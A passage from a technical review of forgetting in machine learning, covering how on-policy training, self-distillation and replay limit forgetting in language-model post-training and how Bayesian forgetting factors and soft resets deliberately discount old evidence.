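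Studies disagree on how tightly KL and forgetting are linked. Shenfeld and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.71 in language models, while the correlation in *Retaining by Doing* implies about 0.27. The two used different fits, data and estimates of KL, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but both are well below the 0.96 of the toy task. That task has one small network and one old ability, so an update that changes the outputs on the new task is likely to change the old ones too. A language model has thousands of abilities, and some may change a great deal while its outputs on the new task barely change.

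New-task KL is easier to measure than old-task KL but has weaker theoretical support as a predictor of forgetting. Calculating both for the same runs, on tasks as unfamiliar as those in MRCL, would show how much less accurately new-task KL predicts forgetting. Luo and colleagues measured old-task KL for GSPO and CPO, but two methods are too few to show which KL is the better predictor.

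## Training language models on their own outputs to limit drift

*RL's Razor* reports that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without a penalty for diverging from the base model. Supervised fine-tuning may train the model on answers it would almost never write, and raising the probability of those answers necessarily lowers that of others. On-policy training uses the model's own outputs, so it mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives.

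### A picture with two modes

*Retaining by Doing* illustrates the difference with a simulation in which every possible output is a point on a line. The model's distribution has two modes, or peaks. The larger mode contains old answers, and the smaller one contains the model's first attempts at a new task. The target distribution has an old mode in almost the same place but a new mode further along the line, so training should move the smaller mode and leave the larger one alone.

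Supervised training uses samples from the target's new mode, where the model has almost no probability. The loss on these samples is very large, and the quickest way to reduce it is to widen the model's smaller mode and take probability from its old mode. On-policy training uses samples from the model itself. Samples from the old mode already fit the target and change the model little, while samples from the smaller mode move that mode towards the new answers.

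The simulation measured how much area the model shared with each target mode, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the time the score on the new mode had risen by 0.9, supervised training had lowered the score on the old mode by 0.12, while on-policy training had left it largely intact. Supervised training at a lower learning rate failed to reach the new mode.

This advantage depends on the model starting with two modes. A model with one mode can reach the new answers only by moving or stretching the mode that holds the old ones. In that case, on-policy training lost 0.70 on the old answers and supervised training lost 0.64. Even with two modes, on-policy training began to cause forgetting when the new answers were far from the model's initial outputs. This is consistent with the heavy forgetting that Luo and colleagues found on unfamiliar visual tasks.

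### Which objective drains the old mode

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. They write the target and the model as mixtures:

target = α p_old + (1 − α) p_new,

model = β q_old + (1 − β) q_new.

The model can forget in two ways. Its weight on the old mode, β, can fall to zero, or the old mode can shift so that q_old no longer matches p_old.

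In the simplest case, the modes do not overlap, the model already has the right shape for each, and training can change only β. Supervised training on new data minimises

KL(p_new‖model) = −ln(1 − β),

while on-policy training towards the mixture minimises

KL(model‖target) = β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)).

The table gives both losses for a target that keeps three quarters of its probability on old answers (α = 0.75).

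| Model's weight on the old mode (β) | Supervised loss, new data only | On-policy loss, mixed target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

The new data contain no old answers, so moving probability away from those answers keeps lowering the supervised loss until the old mode is empty. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove the same result for overlapping Gaussians of equal covariance. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of β, the weight on the old mode, is β minus the average probability, under the model, that a new example came from the old mode. When the modes are far apart, that average is almost zero and every update shrinks β.

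The on-policy loss is lowest at β = α, so the old mode keeps its share. The old mode can still shift a little, because some outputs could plausibly belong to either mode. The bound on this effect shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the modes. A standard measure of overlap for two such bell curves is e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The overlap is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

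These results assume unlimited samples, an old mode that is correct at the start, and separate parameters for each mode. The last assumption is the least plausible for a neural network, because both modes depend on the same weights and an update to one can shift the other even if their outputs never overlap.

The comparison also changes both the order of the KL divergence and the target at once. The supervised target contains only new answers, while the on-policy target is a mixture that includes old ones. On-policy training towards the new answers alone would also drive β to zero. Conversely, the paper proves that if a fraction λ of the supervised data consists of old examples, the best β is λ. The theorems are therefore at least as much about keeping old answers in the target as about the order of the KL divergence.

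In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the target distribution is the base model's probability of each reply multiplied by e^(reward/k), where k is the strength of the penalty, and rescaled to sum to 1. With k = 0.05, the value in *Retaining by Doing*, a correct reply's probability increases by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, relative to a wrong one's. The base model's answer to a new question therefore stays likely only if it is also rewarded.

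Old tasks usually also have different prompts, which never appear in the new training. So the two-mode picture explains well how a model can keep several ways of answering one question, but explains less well why training on arithmetic leaves the ability to follow instructions intact.

### Separating the data from the penalty

The language-model experiments in *Retaining by Doing* support the on-policy explanation more directly. *Retaining by Doing* trained Llama and Qwen models separately on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an equation that reaches a target number. The supervised runs used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

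| Model and task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
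| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

*RL's Razor* also tested REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, which trains the model on its own correct replies without comparing them with others. The model learned less than with GRPO but forgot far less than with supervised fine-tuning, so GRPO's comparison of replies cannot be the main source of protection against forgetting.

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same in every case except the instruction-tuned Llama models.

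The replies also need to be fairly recent. One version of supervised fine-tuning used correct replies that the model had written before training began, which match the model at the first update but become outdated as it changes. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these replies for the knowledge task, its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points when it trained on the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO.

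Generating new replies at the start of each pass through the data was enough for the Qwen models to equal or exceed the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. This is useful for developers because generating replies in large batches is more efficient than generating new ones for every update.

### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

Many data sets contain examples of good answers but no way to score new ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced a method for using such examples on-policy. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, or SDFT, relies on a language model's ability to imitate an example in its prompt without any training. One model plays two roles, student and teacher:

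1. Take a question and an expert's demonstration of how to answer it.
2. Give the student the question alone and let it write a reply.
3. Give the teacher the question and the demonstration, and compute its probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's reply. The teacher writes nothing itself.
4. Update the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.
5. Move the teacher's weights a small step towards the student's, so that they follow a moving average of them.

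DiSC, by Padmanabhan and colleagues, uses a similar teacher, but SDFT compares the teacher and student on text the student generated. If the demonstration gives the new name of Kazakhstan's capital and the student's reply begins "The capital is", the update moves probability from "Nur-Sultan" to "Astana" at the next position and changes little at the earlier ones.

The method works only if the demonstration makes the teacher better without making it very different from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on a task that requires choosing the right software tool. The base model solved 42% of the examples, and the same model given demonstrations solved all of them. Its KL divergence from the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning.

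The derivation of SDFT puts the student first in the KL divergence, which is the on-policy order in the two-mode analysis, but putting the teacher first worked best in practice. Who writes the training text may therefore matter more than the order of the divergence. A test on the tool task supports this reading. Training the student on replies written by the same teacher gave worse results than SDFT, even when the student was trained to match the teacher's full probabilities.

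The main experiments trained Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. SDFT reached higher accuracy on the new tasks than supervised fine-tuning, and it was the only method to improve without a significant loss on six general benchmarks. A variant of supervised fine-tuning that reweights the examples to imitate on-policy data reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. Adding a repair stage that distilled the base model's behaviour back into the trained model recovered only some of the losses.

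They also trained one model on the three skills in turn. With SDFT, the model kept earlier skills as it learned new ones, but with supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved to the next. Their chart scales accuracy on each task from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the best that either method reached), which shows the pattern clearly but not the size of the losses in percentage points. The sequence was also short, with only three skills.

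To test the learning of new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, after the model's original training data ended. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required the facts without asking for them outright.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
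| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

These facts add to the model's knowledge without contradicting it, so the test does not show how well SDFT replaces an outdated answer. It may do this poorly, because the method struggled when the desired behaviour was very different from the model's own, such as when teaching a model that answers directly to write out its reasoning first.

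SDFT also depends on a capable teacher. On the chemistry questions, it scored below supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points above it with 7 billion parameters and 7 points above it with 14 billion. It took about four times as long to train. The student model sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for a teacher that has a text in its prompt. Ignoring the first few tokens of each reply during training suppressed these phrases.

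### The dispute over self-distillation policy optimisation

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to tasks that produce feedback. In self-distillation policy optimisation, or SDPO, the student attempts a problem. The teacher then receives the problem with an error message, or with a correct solution from another attempt, and recalculates the probability of each token in the student's attempt. GRPO gives every token in a reply the same credit, whereas SDPO can lower the probability of only the expression that caused a program to crash.

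After training Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems, they tested it on four sets of other tasks.

| | Programming | Following instructions | Difficult requests | Creative writing | Knowledge and reasoning | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

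SDPO learned more and scored slightly higher on every other test. But the two methods' averages differ by only 0.6 points, and both models lost about a fifth of their score in creative writing. There is strong evidence that SDPO learns better, but the evidence that it forgets less is weak and comes from a single training task.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), using a longer sequence of tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO with a frozen teacher raised the mathematics score from 33% to 56%, while GRPO raised it to 45%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and its tool-use score was 10%, compared with 49% for the base model. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the student after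 each update, SDPO's scores fell to almost zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the base model in every category.

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. If the teacher is slightly biased towards a useless pattern, such as an odd phrase or a redundant check, the student learns to reproduce it wherever it applies. The moving average then carries the student's bias back into the teacher, where it is stronger in the next round. At a rate of 5%, ten updates replace about 40% of the teacher's original weights, so errors return quickly.

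To test this explanation, they kept the teacher frozen for ten updates at a time, then moved it 40% of the way to the student. This updates the teacher about as much overall, but not at every step. In training on mathematics alone, the average over five benchmarks rose from 65.3% to 71.8%. Hübotter and colleagues had also found that training eventually diverged when the current student was its own teacher, so they updated the teacher with a slower moving average, at a rate of 1%, or kept it close to its initial version.

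The loop cannot fully explain the forgetting, because the version with a frozen teacher also forgot, even though a frozen teacher does not copy the student's habits during a task. Wang and colleagues base a second explanation on the policy-gradient theorem in *RL's Razor*. Among all distributions with a given success rate, one is closest to the base model in KL. If the teacher leads the student to a different distribution with the same success rate, the student's KL from the base exceeds that closest distribution's KL from the base by the student's KL from the closest distribution.

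In the earlier example with two correct replies, the closest distribution that is always correct has a KL of 0.51 from the base. If the teacher's solution uses reply B, the student may learn to give only B, which has a KL of 1.61. The extra 1.10 does not improve accuracy. This is a sound reason to expect unnecessary drift, but the identity holds for any training method, including GRPO when it misses the closest distribution, so it does not prove that SDPO drifts further.

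The experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because SDPO used a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO's and four times as many questions per update. Wang and colleagues took the learning rates from the original SDPO work, so the comparison is a fair test of the recommended settings. But the higher learning rate alone could account for much of the larger weight changes they measured. A comparison at equal learning rates, or at equal accuracy on each new task, would show how much of the forgetting comes from token-by-token teaching.

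The type of model may matter too. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier successes mostly involved models that answer without long reasoning, or training that kept replies short or switched reasoning off. When they trained five reasoning models with a teacher that was given the full solution, average accuracy on competition mathematics fell in all five, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. A larger teacher without the solution raised the smallest model's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2%, but the same teacher with the solution lowered it to 35.0%.

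A teacher model that already has the answer doesn't need to check its work, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to check its own work less often. This did little harm when replies were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and sometimes helped by making them shorter. It did harm at limits of 32,000 tokens and above, where the original models benefited from reconsidering.

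Reply length may also have inflated SDPO's early gains in mathematics. The base model scored 33% on two years of a competition in Wang and colleagues' tests, but 80% on the same two years in Kaur and colleagues' tests, which allowed 38,912 tokens. Wang and colleagues capped replies at 14,336 tokens in training. If they tested with a similar limit, many of the base model's replies were probably cut off, and a method that shortened replies would raise the score without improving the mathematics. This could explain why SDPO training on programming alone raised the mathematics score to 50%, but it does not easily explain the fall to 10% on tool use.

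### Forgetting within the trained task

On-policy training can also make a model lose abilities within the task it is being trained on. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on fixed sets of problems, where the task stays the same but the training data still change because the model generates them. They call the resulting loss of abilities "endogenous forgetting".

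GRPO contributes to forgetting because the model learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong replies. If it solves a problem 99% of the time, a group of eight replies is entirely correct in about 92% of cases and provides no signal to maintain the skill. Updates from other problems can then erode it. If the success rate falls to 1%, about 92% of groups are entirely wrong, so the model rarely gets a signal to relearn the skill.

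Average accuracy can rise throughout this process, so Shen and colleagues track each problem separately. They call forgetting "unrecovered loss" and, like Chaudhry and colleagues, measure it from the best earlier score. If a model's success rate on a problem goes from 20% to 80% and then falls to 50%, the gain up to the peak is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 30 points and the net improvement is 30 points.

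One experiment isolated the effect of the changing data by reusing successful replies from reinforcement learning runs for supervised training from the same base model. One version was trained on the replies in their original order and the other in random order. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task. For a Llama model learning to program, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order. Since the replies were identical, only their order could have caused the difference.

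Shuffling requires replies that the model has not yet generated, so it can't be used in real training. Replay is the practical substitute. Shen and colleagues stored correct replies as the model found them and added a small supervised loss on a sample of these, favouring problems that the model rarely solved. The table compares standard GRPO with the replay version. The middle columns give the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt and at least once in 64 attempts.

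| Task and model | One attempt | 64 attempts | Unrecovered loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.4% → 96.6% | 98.0% → 100% | 5.7 → 2.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 34.4% → 41.3% | 68.8% → 75.5% | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7% → 19.9% | 42.7% → 57.8% | 7.7 → 1.7 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% → 59.6% | 69.8% → 77.9% | 9.1 → 6.6 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.8% → 58.6% | 31.8% → 59.4% | 0.2 → 1.7 |

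Replay helped most with solutions that the model found only occasionally. In mathematics and programming, standard GRPO made the first attempt more reliable but lowered the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts below the base model's. Replay prevented much of this decline. It usually reduced the peak gains too, but it reduced the losses by more, except in programming with Llama.

In letter arithmetic, where each letter stands for a digit, standard GRPO had little to forget because it stopped learning early. The share of problems with both right and wrong replies fell to zero, which left no training signal. Replay restored some lost solutions and kept training going. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe a similar failure in the two-mode model. If only 1% of a model's outputs come from the old mode, a batch of 64 contains none of them about 53% of the time. Stored examples can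 protect an answer the model no longer samples, which on-policy training cannot do.

A KL penalty towards the base model was less reliable than replay. It reduced forgetting but also held back learning, and in mathematics it left more unrecovered loss than replay did. In programming, where the base model could already solve nearly all the problems it would ever solve in 64 attempts, the penalty kept most of those problems solvable. At high learning rates in mathematics, standard GRPO collapsed, and the penalty did not consistently prevent this, while replay kept training stable. The penalty protects only the abilities the model started with, because the base model does not contain the solutions discovered later in training.

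## Giving old evidence less weight on purpose

The methods described so far assume that old behaviour is still useful and try to keep it. Deliberate forgetting reduces the influence of old data or old parameters so that a model can adapt when the world has changed. The designer chooses how fast old evidence fades, or gives the algorithm a rule for working this out, whereas catastrophic forgetting is unintended, as when McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its old sums.

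### Why certainty slows learning

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity. After each observation, it multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observation given that value. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next observation. This rule gives an observation from years ago the same weight as one from today, which is correct if the quantity never changes.

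Suppose the learner estimates a number from measurements, and both its prior and the measurement noise have a variance of 1. After N measurements, its posterior variance is 1/(N + 1), whatever the measurements were. After 99 measurements it is 0.01. If the true value then jumps by 1, the next 100 measurements move the estimate only about halfway to the new value, and it takes about 900 to cover 90% of the distance. By then the learner's posterior standard deviation is about 0.03, but its estimate is still wrong by about 0.1.

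Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022), in *BAM*, trace this problem to the law of total variance:

Var(θ | old data) = E[ Var(θ | old and new data) ] + Var( E[θ | old and new data] ).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the expected variance after new data arrive cannot exceed the variance before. They write that this holds whatever distribution the data really come from, which is slightly too strong. In the example above, no possible measurement can raise the variance, but in general the average is taken over the data the learner expects, and surprising data can make the learner less certain. If a learner's belief about a coin is equivalent to having seen nine heads and one tail, another tail raises the variance of its estimate from 0.0082 to 0.0124. Over a long stream, however, the accumulated observations usually outweigh new ones, and the learner's beliefs become slow to change.

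### Lag and noise in a worked example

A learner that discounts old evidence responds faster, but it also averages over fewer observations. The simplest case shows both effects. A target θ moves by d at every step, and the learner sees a measurement y of its current position with noise of variance 1. It chooses its new estimate m to minimise

(m − y_t)² + s(m − m_{t−1})²,

where m_{t−1} is its previous estimate and s is the strength of the penalty on moving away from it. Setting the slope to zero gives

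m_t = (y_t + s·m_{t−1}) / (1 + s).

The previous estimate was itself an average of this kind, so the measurement from k steps ago has a weight of (1/(1 + s)) · (s/(1 + s))^k. With s = 2.5, the weights are 0.29 for the newest measurement, then 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, a pattern called exponential forgetting. The penalty discards the past at a steady rate because its reference keeps moving, even though it looks like it protects the past.

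Let e be the average error once the process has settled. Before each update, the target moves d further from the old estimate, so e = s(e − d)/(1 + s). This gives e = −s·d, so the estimate lags behind the target by s·d. The variance v due to noise satisfies v = (1 + s²v)/(1 + s)², which gives v = 1/(1 + 2s). The total squared error is s²d² + 1/(1 + 2s), shown here for d = 0.1.

| Penalty strength s | Squared lag | Noise variance | Total squared error |
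|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

With no penalty, the learner follows all the noise. With s = 10, it averages out the noise but lags so far behind the target that it does slightly worse than with no memory. The best value of s is about 2.6. If the target moved ten times more slowly, the best value would be about 13, and the total error would fall to about 0.05. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) derives a similar trade-off between noise and lag for a running estimate of how common a class is.

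A Bayesian learner that assumes the world is fixed averages all the measurements equally, which does much worse. After n steps, this average lags by d(n − 1)/2. With d = 0.1, the lag is nearly 5 after 100 steps and keeps growing.

### Fixed and moving references

The result also depends on where the reference is. If the penalty ties the estimate to the starting point m₀ instead of the previous estimate, the solution is (y_t + s·m₀)/(1 + s), and the average error is s/(1 + s) times the distance the target has moved. With s = 2.5 and d = 0.1, this error is about 7.1 after 100 steps and grows as long as the drift continues, whereas the lag with a moving reference stays at 0.25. The fixed reference is better when the target stays near its starting point, because it reduces the noise variance to 0.08, compared with 0.17 for the moving one.

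Output penalties behave in the same way. In the example of Kazakhstan's capital, a fixed reference and a penalty strength of 3 held the probability of "Astana" at a quarter. Suppose the developer instead replaces the reference with the newly trained model after each round. If q is the probability of "Astana", each round now gives

q_new = (1 + 3·q_old) / 4,

so the probability rises from 25% to 44%, then 58%, and reaches 94% after ten rounds.

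Replacing the reference also weakens the protection of everything else. Any accidental error at an anchor becomes part of the next reference, and the penalty then preserves it. Li and Hoiem's method re-recorded its targets before each task and performed worse over long sequences, and Wang and colleagues saw a moving teacher pass a student's errors back to it. A single penalty uses either a moving or a fixed reference for every answer, even though a moving one suits only the answers that should change.

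### Forgetting factors

In Bayesian terms, the usual way to discount the past is to raise the old posterior to a power ρ between 0 and 1 before combining it with new data:

p_new(θ) ∝ p(new data | θ) · [p_old(θ)]^ρ.

Setting ρ to 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian update, and setting it to 0 discards all earlier evidence. In between, a batch from k updates ago counts with weight ρ^k. For a bell curve, raising it to the power ρ leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by ρ. With noise of variance 1, the learner's precision (the inverse of its variance) then goes from P to ρP + 1 at each step and settles at 1/(1 − ρ). The learner therefore never becomes more certain than it would be after that many equally weighted observations, which is 10 for ρ = 0.9 and 200 for ρ = 0.995. In the long run, this is the same estimator as in the worked example, with ρ = s/(1 + s). The penalty strength of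 2.5 used there corresponds to a factor of about 0.71 and a memory of 3.5 observations.

Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy (2018), in *Dynamic trees for streaming and massive data contexts*, tested this on decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions and fit a simple model in each. Their algorithm keeps a fixed number of recent examples and folds older ones into the prior, with a forgetting factor that sets how much weight the older ones keep. They made one term of a synthetic prediction problem rise and fall over time. As the factor increased from 0 to 1, prediction error fell and then rose. The best value was 0.8 when a full cycle took 1,000 steps and 0.97 when it took 10,000, as the worked example would suggest.

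In another test, the problem became complicated for 10,000 steps and then simple again. All the versions grew deeper trees when the complexity rose. Afterwards, only the version with forgetting simplified its model by returning to shallow trees, because the others still gave full weight to evidence for distinctions that no longer existed.

Choosing the factor is harder in applications. The fraud-detection system in *FraudFox* (2026) forgets by increasing the model's uncertainty, which gives new observations more influence. It was difficult to estimate how fast fraud patterns were changing, so the system bases each observation's weight on the time since the customer placed the order.

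A forgetting factor can also be combined with a fixed anchor. Xu, Mateos Buckstein and Lu (2026), in *Online Bayesian Node Classification on Inductive Graphs under Distribution Shift*, classify items in a growing network, such as papers linked by citations. They freeze most of a trained neural network and keep updating a probability distribution over the last layer's weights W:

p_new(W) ∝ p(new data | W) · [p_old(W)]^ρ · exp( −(β/2) Σ (W − W*)²/v* ).

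Here W* and v* are the means and variances at the end of the original training. The last factor is a fixed anchor of strength β. Like EWC, it constrains a weight more tightly when the original data determined that weight more precisely. In the scalar example, any fixed anchor of constant strength leaves an error that grows with the distance from the original value, so this design suits data that fluctuate around the original distribution better than data that move away from it permanently.

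Their method had the best accuracy on all five benchmarks. Its largest lead over the best competing method of a different type was 17 percentage points, on a citation network called Cora. But the models trained on only 135 Cora papers before another 2,573 arrived in a stream, and several of the competing methods did not learn from the stream at all. The large gain is therefore good evidence for continuing to learn, but much weaker evidence for this particular mixture of forgetting and anchoring.

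Giving old data less weight has little effect on a model flexible enough to fit all its training data exactly, because once an old example's error is zero, reducing the weight on that error changes nothing. In *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026), one such model, a linear model with far more parameters than data points, made nearly the same errors with a forgetting factor of 0.9 as with none. Large neural networks can often fit their training data exactly too, which is a reason to apply forgetting to the network's weights or outputs instead of only to the loss on old examples.

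### Drifting back towards the prior

Raising a posterior to a power makes the learner less certain but does not move its estimate. If no informative data arrive for a long time, the variance grows without limit. That is awkward for a neural network, in which weights of arbitrary size train badly. An alternative is to let the belief drift back to the prior. Suppose the prior has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the current belief has mean μ and variance σ². Before each new batch, the learner replaces them with

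mean: γμ + (1 − γ)μ₀,

variance: γ²σ² + (1 − γ²)σ₀².

When γ is 1, nothing changes, and when it is 0, the learner returns to the prior. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the current belief has mean 2 and variance 0.01, then setting γ to 0.9 moves the mean to 1.8 and raises the variance to about 0.2. If the measurement noise has a variance of 1, the weight of the next measurement rises from 1% to about 17%.

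*Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks for Non-Stationary Data* (Kurle, Cseke and colleagues, 2020) applies both kinds of forgetting to neural networks. Its method represents beliefs about each weight as a bell curve, and also stores some raw examples whose information the bell curves would capture badly.

A more recent method, Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), builds the drift into every update. In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) start from the posterior given only a window of the last N batches. Updating it exactly would require removing the contribution of the batch that has just left the window, but the learner has not stored that batch. They therefore assume that every batch contributed equally and remove one Nth of the accumulated evidence. This amounts to a forgetting factor of 1 − 1/N,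 so a batch loses weight gradually instead of all at once. For large N, a batch from N updates ago still has about 37% of its original weight.

For each network weight, the resulting update of the mean is

Δμ = −σ² · (slope of the loss) + σ²(μ₀ − μ)/(Nσ₀²).

The variance acts as a learning rate, so the more uncertain a weight is, the more it moves. The second term pulls the weight towards the prior. A companion rule keeps the variance from shrinking to zero. Without forgetting (an infinite N), the variances do shrink to zero and the network stops learning, which Bonnet and colleagues call "catastrophic remembering".

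On 200 Permuted MNIST tasks, a Bayesian method without forgetting could eventually learn new tasks to only about 70% accuracy. MESU scored 91.4% on the tasks inside its memory window, compared with 88.5% for a running version of EWC and 87.0% for synaptic intelligence, both of which needed to know the task boundaries. The network had only 50 hidden units, so it had little room for 200 tasks, and a larger one might have needed to forget less. MESU forgets the oldest tasks by design and cannot recall them.

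Forgetting helped even when the data didn't change. After 1,000 passes through standard MNIST, the methods without forgetting became so confident that their uncertainty no longer distinguished digits from unfamiliar images, while MESU's still did. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to networks with binary weights, and reports that a small N returns the weights to the prior faster, while a large N can make the network rigid.

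### Soft Resets

A constant rate of forgetting is a poor compromise when long calm periods alternate with sudden changes. In the scalar example, the error after a jump shrinks by a factor of s/(1 + s) per step, so it takes about 7 steps to fall to a tenth when s = 2.5 and about 24 when s = 10. Ideally, s would be high in calm periods and low just after a jump, but this requires the learner to track the changes. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) covers many methods that do this. It gives the learner an extra variable, such as the time since the last abrupt change, and lets the learner's prior for the next observation depend on that variable.

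Soft Resets estimates the amount of change from each new batch. Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, use the drift towards the prior described above, with the network's initial weights θ₀ as the centre of the prior. They reason that a freshly initialised network can learn any of the tasks, so the region around θ₀ is a good place from which to start again. For each batch, the standard version does the following:

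1. Predict the labels with the current weights θ, and record the accuracy.
2. Set γ to 1 for every layer, which means no drift.
3. Sample weights from the drifted distribution, compute the probability they give to the correct labels, and adjust each γ in the direction that raises it.
4. Move the weights to γθ + (1 − γ)θ₀, and increase the learning rate.
5. Take an ordinary gradient step from there.

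If the current weights predict the new batch well, γ stays near 1 and training proceeds as usual. If weights that are less certain and closer to their initial values would predict it better, γ falls. The learning rate is multiplied by γ² + (1 − γ²)/r², where r is the assumed uncertainty of the current weights relative to the initial ones. With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the learning rate rises by 57%. A soft reset can move a layer 10% of the way back to its initial values and keep most of what it has learned, whereas a hard reset returns the weights to random values.

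Galashov and colleagues tested the method on sequences of tasks that all used the same 10,000 images, with either newly scrambled pixels or new random labels for each task. Soft Resets always beat doing a full reset at every task boundary, and it beat most of the other methods, although it was not given the boundaries. On the random-label tasks, γ fell sharply when a new task began. Scrambling large patches instead of single pixels gave the tasks more in common, and the resets became milder. A Bayesian version that also tracked the uncertainty of every weight did best but needed more computation.

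L2 Init, one of the rival methods, penalises distance from the initial weights, which in effect serve as a fixed reference. It did well when the network had time to memorise each set of random labels, but only about as well as a full reset when training on each task was too short for that. Galashov and colleagues show that L2 Init corresponds to one version of their method with γ held at 0, a setting that makes no use of what successive tasks have in common.

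Soft Resets had a small advantage over plain training when tasks were short, and the advantage grew with task length. In reinforcement learning on two simulated walking and hopping robots, Soft Resets helped most when the agent made many updates for each batch of new experience. In these experiments, the drift mostly affected the part of the network that estimates future reward and left the part that chooses actions almost unchanged. Each experiment used only three random seeds.

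All these experiments scored the network on its current task. Old random labels have no value once the labels change, so the tests favour forgetting and cannot show the harm it does. Galashov and colleagues say they did not design the method to prevent catastrophic forgetting. A large jump in the data lowers γ for a whole layer, and the algorithm does not check whether that layer also supports an old skill that is still needed.

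*Forgetting While Remembering, an Invariant Online Data-Driven Predictive Control Formulation* (2026) also learns the speed of adaptation from how well the model predicts new data. A single observation is a noisy guide to the right speed, so the method averages its adjustments over recent observations. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) applies forgetting to a reinforcement learning agent's outputs by letting its estimates of future reward decay towards a baseline. The method had the best average rank across six changing environments. With an optimistic baseline, the decay also encourages the agent to explore, because options it has not tried recently look attractive again.

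### When old conditions return

One objection to giving old evidence less weight is that old facts sometimes become true again. Kazakhstan's capital was called Astana until 2019, when it was renamed Nur-Sultan, and it became Astana again in September 2022. In late 2022, a learner that halves the weight of its evidence every year would give an article from 2018 an eighth of the weight of one from 2021, even though the older article has the right name.

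Nassar and colleagues' method, Bayes with Adaptive Memory, responds by choosing which past observations to use. The learner stores every earlier batch D_j and builds its prior for the new batch as

p(θ) · Π p(D_j | θ)^{w_j},

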